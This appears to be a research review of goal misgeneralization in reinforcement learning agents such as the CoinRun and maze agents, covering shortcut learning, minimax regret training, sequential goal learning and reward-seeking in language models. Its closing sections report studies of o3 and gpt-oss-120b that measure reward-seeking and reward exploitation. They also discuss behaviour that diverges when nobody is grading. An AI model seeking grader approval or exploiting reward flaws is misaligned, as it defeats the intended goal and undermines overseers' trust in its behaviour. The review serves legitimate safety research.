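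Applying the definition to CoinRun would be difficult. The result depends on which goals are on the list, and Langosco and colleagues concede that choosing a useful list and weights is generally hard. The calculation also quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments. A natural way to find out how an agent pursuing a given reward would behave is to train one, but that is not feasible for every reward on the list. The researchers also call the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system of several agents does not fit easily into either group. The maze mouse poses another problem, because a list of single squares would contain the cheese and the corner but not a tendency to go for the cheese when it looks close and for the corner otherwise.

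### Shortcut learning with worse consequences

These failures resemble ordinary shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that accompanies the right answer in training, then fails when the two no longer occur together. For example, an image classifier may recognize cows by the grass around them, and the CoinRun agent finds coins by going right. Langosco and colleagues describe their CoinRun and Maze levels as underspecified, meaning that many solutions fit the training equally well.

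The evidence from inside the networks supports this view. Hilton and colleagues thought that an agent could solve CoinRun with simple visual shortcuts, such as spotting small arrangements of pixels, which work on the game's narrow range of images but behave unpredictably on others. The critic used the end wall as a sign of reward, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that the Maze II agents relied on a single color channel. Both are typical shortcuts, and none of these mechanisms is specific to goals.

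Langosco and colleagues nevertheless call goal misgeneralization a "natural category", with its own causes and problems. Their argument about the problems is the stronger one, and is close to Mikulik's point that a skilled agent with the wrong aim can do more damage than an unskilled one. Skill and aim are also easier to separate in reinforcement learning than in a classifier, because knowing how an environment works is different from knowing what earns reward in it.

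The case that goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning have distinct causes is weaker, since both involve a misleading proxy. Goal misgeneralization may differ in that the training varies enough to teach general skills but not enough to determine which goal the agent learns. On balance, it looks like a form of shortcut learning that deserves its own name because an agent that has learned a bad shortcut can still act on it skillfully.

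### No sign of an internal optimizer

The experiments grew out of the theory of mesa-optimizers, networks that search through possible plans by some internal standard. The group chose the term "objective robustness" in 2021 partly to keep readers from mistaking the CoinRun agent for a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization. Internal search is neither necessary for an agent to pursue the wrong goal nor enough to make it do so. Goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization are the same problem only under a very broad definition of optimization.

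The agent's behavior does not require search, because a set of learned reactions, such as moving right, jumping at pits and avoiding enemies, would look much the same from outside. The formal test cannot distinguish a planner from a set of reactions that produces the same moves, because it uses only trajectories.

Evidence for an internal planner would have to come from the network's workings, and researchers have since found such evidence in a different game. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a network with memory that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Some of its channels mark the direction a box will later move from each square. The connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, and the network uses them to extend plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a plan runs into an obstacle, negative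 values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another plan can replace it. Researchers found nothing comparable in the CoinRun tests or the work on the maze network.

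## Whether varied training prevents the failure, in these games and in later systems

If the coin's position had varied in training, the agent would have lost its reward by running past it. More varied training is therefore the obvious remedy for goal misgeneralization, and Langosco's group tried it in CoinRun and the maze. How well it works depends on how often the training levels separate the intended goal from the wrong one, and on how much reward an agent loses by pursuing the wrong one.

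### Why an agent picks up a proxy

Varied training and a misleading proxy make the failure possible but not certain. According to the 2021 workshop text that Langosco and Sharkey presented, whether it occurs depends mostly on which solutions the learning process tends to find first.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* follows Hubinger and colleagues in suggesting that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the reward, comes up more often, or is easier for the network to predict. "Move right" is simple because it requires almost no attention to the picture, while an agent that seeks the coin has to find it first. In Keys and Chests, the agent can make progress on collecting keys more often than on opening chests. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately.

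*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) provides some evidence for the role of simplicity. In its maze, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training games and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. The estimated complexity of its policy rose with each stage as its performance improved. The agent learned the corner goal before the intended one, even though most of the training games contradicted it. If training had stopped at the middle stage, the agent would have looked much like the Maze I agent.

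### How much variety the games needed

In CoinRun, the group trained agents with the coin at a random spot 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time, then tested them with the coin always at a random spot. Langosco and Sharkey distinguished agents that died or got stuck from those that missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Moving the coin only 2 percent of the time made the agents much less likely to run past it, and the failure became rarer as the share grew. Even 2 percent of a set of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 levels in which an agent that misses the coin gets no reward.

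The 2021 version of the paper measures capability generalization failure, or lost skill, by counting deaths and stuck characters on the altered test levels. The 2022 version counts them on the training levels, so the two versions' failure rates are not comparable.

The failure was harder to prevent in the maze. The group enlarged the region around the top-right corner where the cheese could appear in training, starting from a single square, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that when the cheese is near the corner, an agent that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway and loses little reward. In CoinRun, a randomly placed coin can be far from the end of the level, and an agent that runs past it loses the whole reward. If this is right, training on a few levels where following the proxy loses most of the reward may be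 more effective than training on many where it loses little.

### Training on the worst levels

Both tests depended on researchers already knowing which proxy to break. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied a training method that searches for the useful levels even when nobody has identified the proxy.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount $C$. Adding non-distinguishing levels never gives the agent an incentive to abandon the proxy, however different the levels look.

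The shortfall is called regret. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, with $V$ standing for the expected reward on the true goal, it is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training optimizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of those levels is distinguishing, rewards run from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly after training. If a share $\beta$ of the later levels is distinguishing, that policy's average reward across all the later levels is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on which policies are easy for the network to learn.

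Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes, and a shortfall of up to 2 percent is acceptable in training. A mouse that always goes to the corner falls short by at most 1 percent, so it passes, but it may get nothing if the cheese is elsewhere in all later mazes.

Minimax regret training replaces the fixed mix with an adversary, a program that chooses the mix $\Lambda$ on which the current policy has the highest regret. The agent then tries to minimize that worst case:

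$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

In the example, the adversary would pick only mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. The mouse's regret would rise from at most 0.01 to as much as 1, above the tolerance of 0.02. Even if the mouse reached the cheese by chance in 40 percent of those mazes, its regret would still be 0.6.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on this measure is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward on any later mix of the same levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has zero regret on every mix. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero regret on this measure has at most $\varepsilon$ regret on the adversary's worst mix, and therefore on every other mix.

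The adversary has to look for high regret rather than low reward. Every policy gets zero reward in a maze with the cheese walled off, so an adversary that looked for low reward could fill the training with mazes that teach nothing. Regret in such a maze is also zero, so an adversary that looks for high regret has no reason to choose it.

### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner during training. In another, it was usually on a dish during training but separate from the dish in the test. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, trying none, all, and shares from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

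Agents trained on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized in the corner world and in Keys and Chests until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the dish world, 1 percent was enough to prevent the failure. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversary. One stored levels with high regret and replayed them, and the other, called ACCEL, also made small random edits to them. In the corner world, every adversarial method prevented the failure when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed 10 percent. The best version of ACCEL prevented it in all three worlds, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

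That version computed the highest possible reward using an algorithm that solved each level exactly, which a real project would rarely have. A more practical version estimated it from the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level. In Keys and Chests, this estimate was too low in levels with few chests, because the agent was unlikely to earn a high reward there by chance. The agent therefore appeared to have little regret in the levels where it was doing badly, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

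The adversaries also performed poorly when distinguishing levels were very rare, because they had few to find and replay. If there were none, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits created some. For cases where no available level separates the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other work on agents that recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which the researchers acknowledge may be false in practice. If an unusual level rewards the wrong behavior, an agent that behaves correctly will have high regret there, and the adversary will keep selecting that level until the agent learns the wrong behavior.

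### Predicting goals from the order of training

Designers often train a system on one task and then on another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young examined whether a later goal replaces an earlier one. They trained 108 agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first. Each agent then faced two objects at a time, covering all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 games per pair.

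Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between a green ring and a black diamond, for example, so the choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the object pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. This figure covers a larger group of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Each agent's preferences were therefore fairly consistent, though the scores came from observing its choices and not from its training history.

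Early goals often persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds. An early goal could also weaken a later one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young model both effects with a method they call latent policy gradients, which simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. In a simplified version, each color and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its two values. Training on an object raises its worth from $v$ to a fixed target $T$, and its color and shape share the increase equally:

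$$\text{increase for each} = \frac{T - v}{2}.$$

Suppose all values start at zero and the target is 1.4. Training on a red diamond raises "red" and "diamond" to 0.7 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.7 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.35 each to "red" and "cross". Without the earlier training, "cross" would have reached 0.7. "Diamond" stays at 0.7 because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

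The full method also allows the network to learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature to change the value of another. Its 57 adjustable settings are the same for all 298 agents. Using only an agent's training history, it predicted the preferred object 87.71 percent of the time, or 79.03 percent when Brown and Young left out the possibility of reaching neither object. Both figures are for the data they used to fit the method.

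In a harder test, they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The average error between the predicted probabilities and the actual choices was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a guess that gave every outcome the same probability. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method on the complete data, so order explains only a small part of the differences among agents.

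These results suggest that adding variety late in training may not remove a proxy the agent has already learned. But well-chosen levels can probably do more than these results suggest. For the 108 agents, the first stage's object was absent from the second stage unless both stages used the same object, so an agent lost no reward by continuing to value it. Moving the coin in a later stage of CoinRun would penalize the old goal directly.

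Brown and Young also found that shape generally influenced their agents more than color, whereas the original Maze II agent had seemed to prefer color, so neither preference seems to be a general rule. They do not compare the two results, but visibility may partly explain the difference. Their agents saw each square of the maze as 16 by 16 pixels, while a thin line in the largest Maze II levels could disappear from the picture. The networks and objects also differed. Even among Brown and Young's agents, the preference depended on the object. The agent trained on a red cross favored crosses over red things, while the one trained on a red diamond favored red things over diamonds. They trained each agent with only one random seed, so their averages are better evidence than any single agent's result.

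### Language models and the pursuit of reward

Shah and colleagues had already extended the examples of this failure to language models in 2022. They gave DeepMind's Gopher a prompt with a few worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When a new expression contained no unknowns, Gopher often asked a needless question. Varying the number of unknowns in the worked examples would be an obvious way to correct this.

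A more general proxy is harder to separate from the intended goal by varying the training. Developers now train language models on many kinds of tasks, and a grader, which is a program or another model, scores the results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They open with the CoinRun agent as an example of a system that produces the right behavior for the wrong reason, but their evidence comes from language models.

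Moving the coin works because it separates "go right" from "get the coin". But "get the coin" and "do whatever earns reward" still produce the same behavior, since both lead to the coin wherever it is. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the source of the same experiments, makes the general point that pursuing the intended goal and seeking reward look identical whenever the grader rewards what the designers intended. If the grader makes a mistake, the behavior differs, but training then favors reward-seeking. Minimax regret does not solve this problem, because an agent that successfully seeks a correct reward has no regret in any training level. The difference could appear later, when nobody is grading the agent or it no longer has a reason to please the grader.

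Varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis based on a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after sufficiently diverse training.

A simple count shows why this could happen. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates, spread evenly across environments. With 10 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be reinforced about 100 times, while a strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, the habit can be reinforced about once, and the general strategy still 1,000 times. A general strategy that the designers want, such as following the user's instructions, would get the same advantage, so variety alone does not determine which general strategy prevails. Most arguments of this kind are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*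 (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which researchers could use to test such arguments.

The model's initial behavior also matters. In a toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that accompanied good actions became more common even though the reward did not depend on it. If no available action showed the trait, training could not increase it. By the same logic, reward-seeking has to appear in some of a model's attempts before training can strengthen it.

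Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking at several points in one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They made two copies of the model from each point and trained them further on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of computer code and users or developers who preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used the style its grader preferred in 80 percent of its answers, and the second used that same style in 30 percent, the grader's influence would be 50 percentage points.

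This influence tended to grow over the training run, while the influence of users and developers stayed fairly flat and near zero when the researchers compared them with authorities other than the grader. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. On one coding style, the grader's influence was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model.

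The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The study was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways. Both studies compared earlier and later versions of a model, so they cannot distinguish the effect of more varied training from that of more training.
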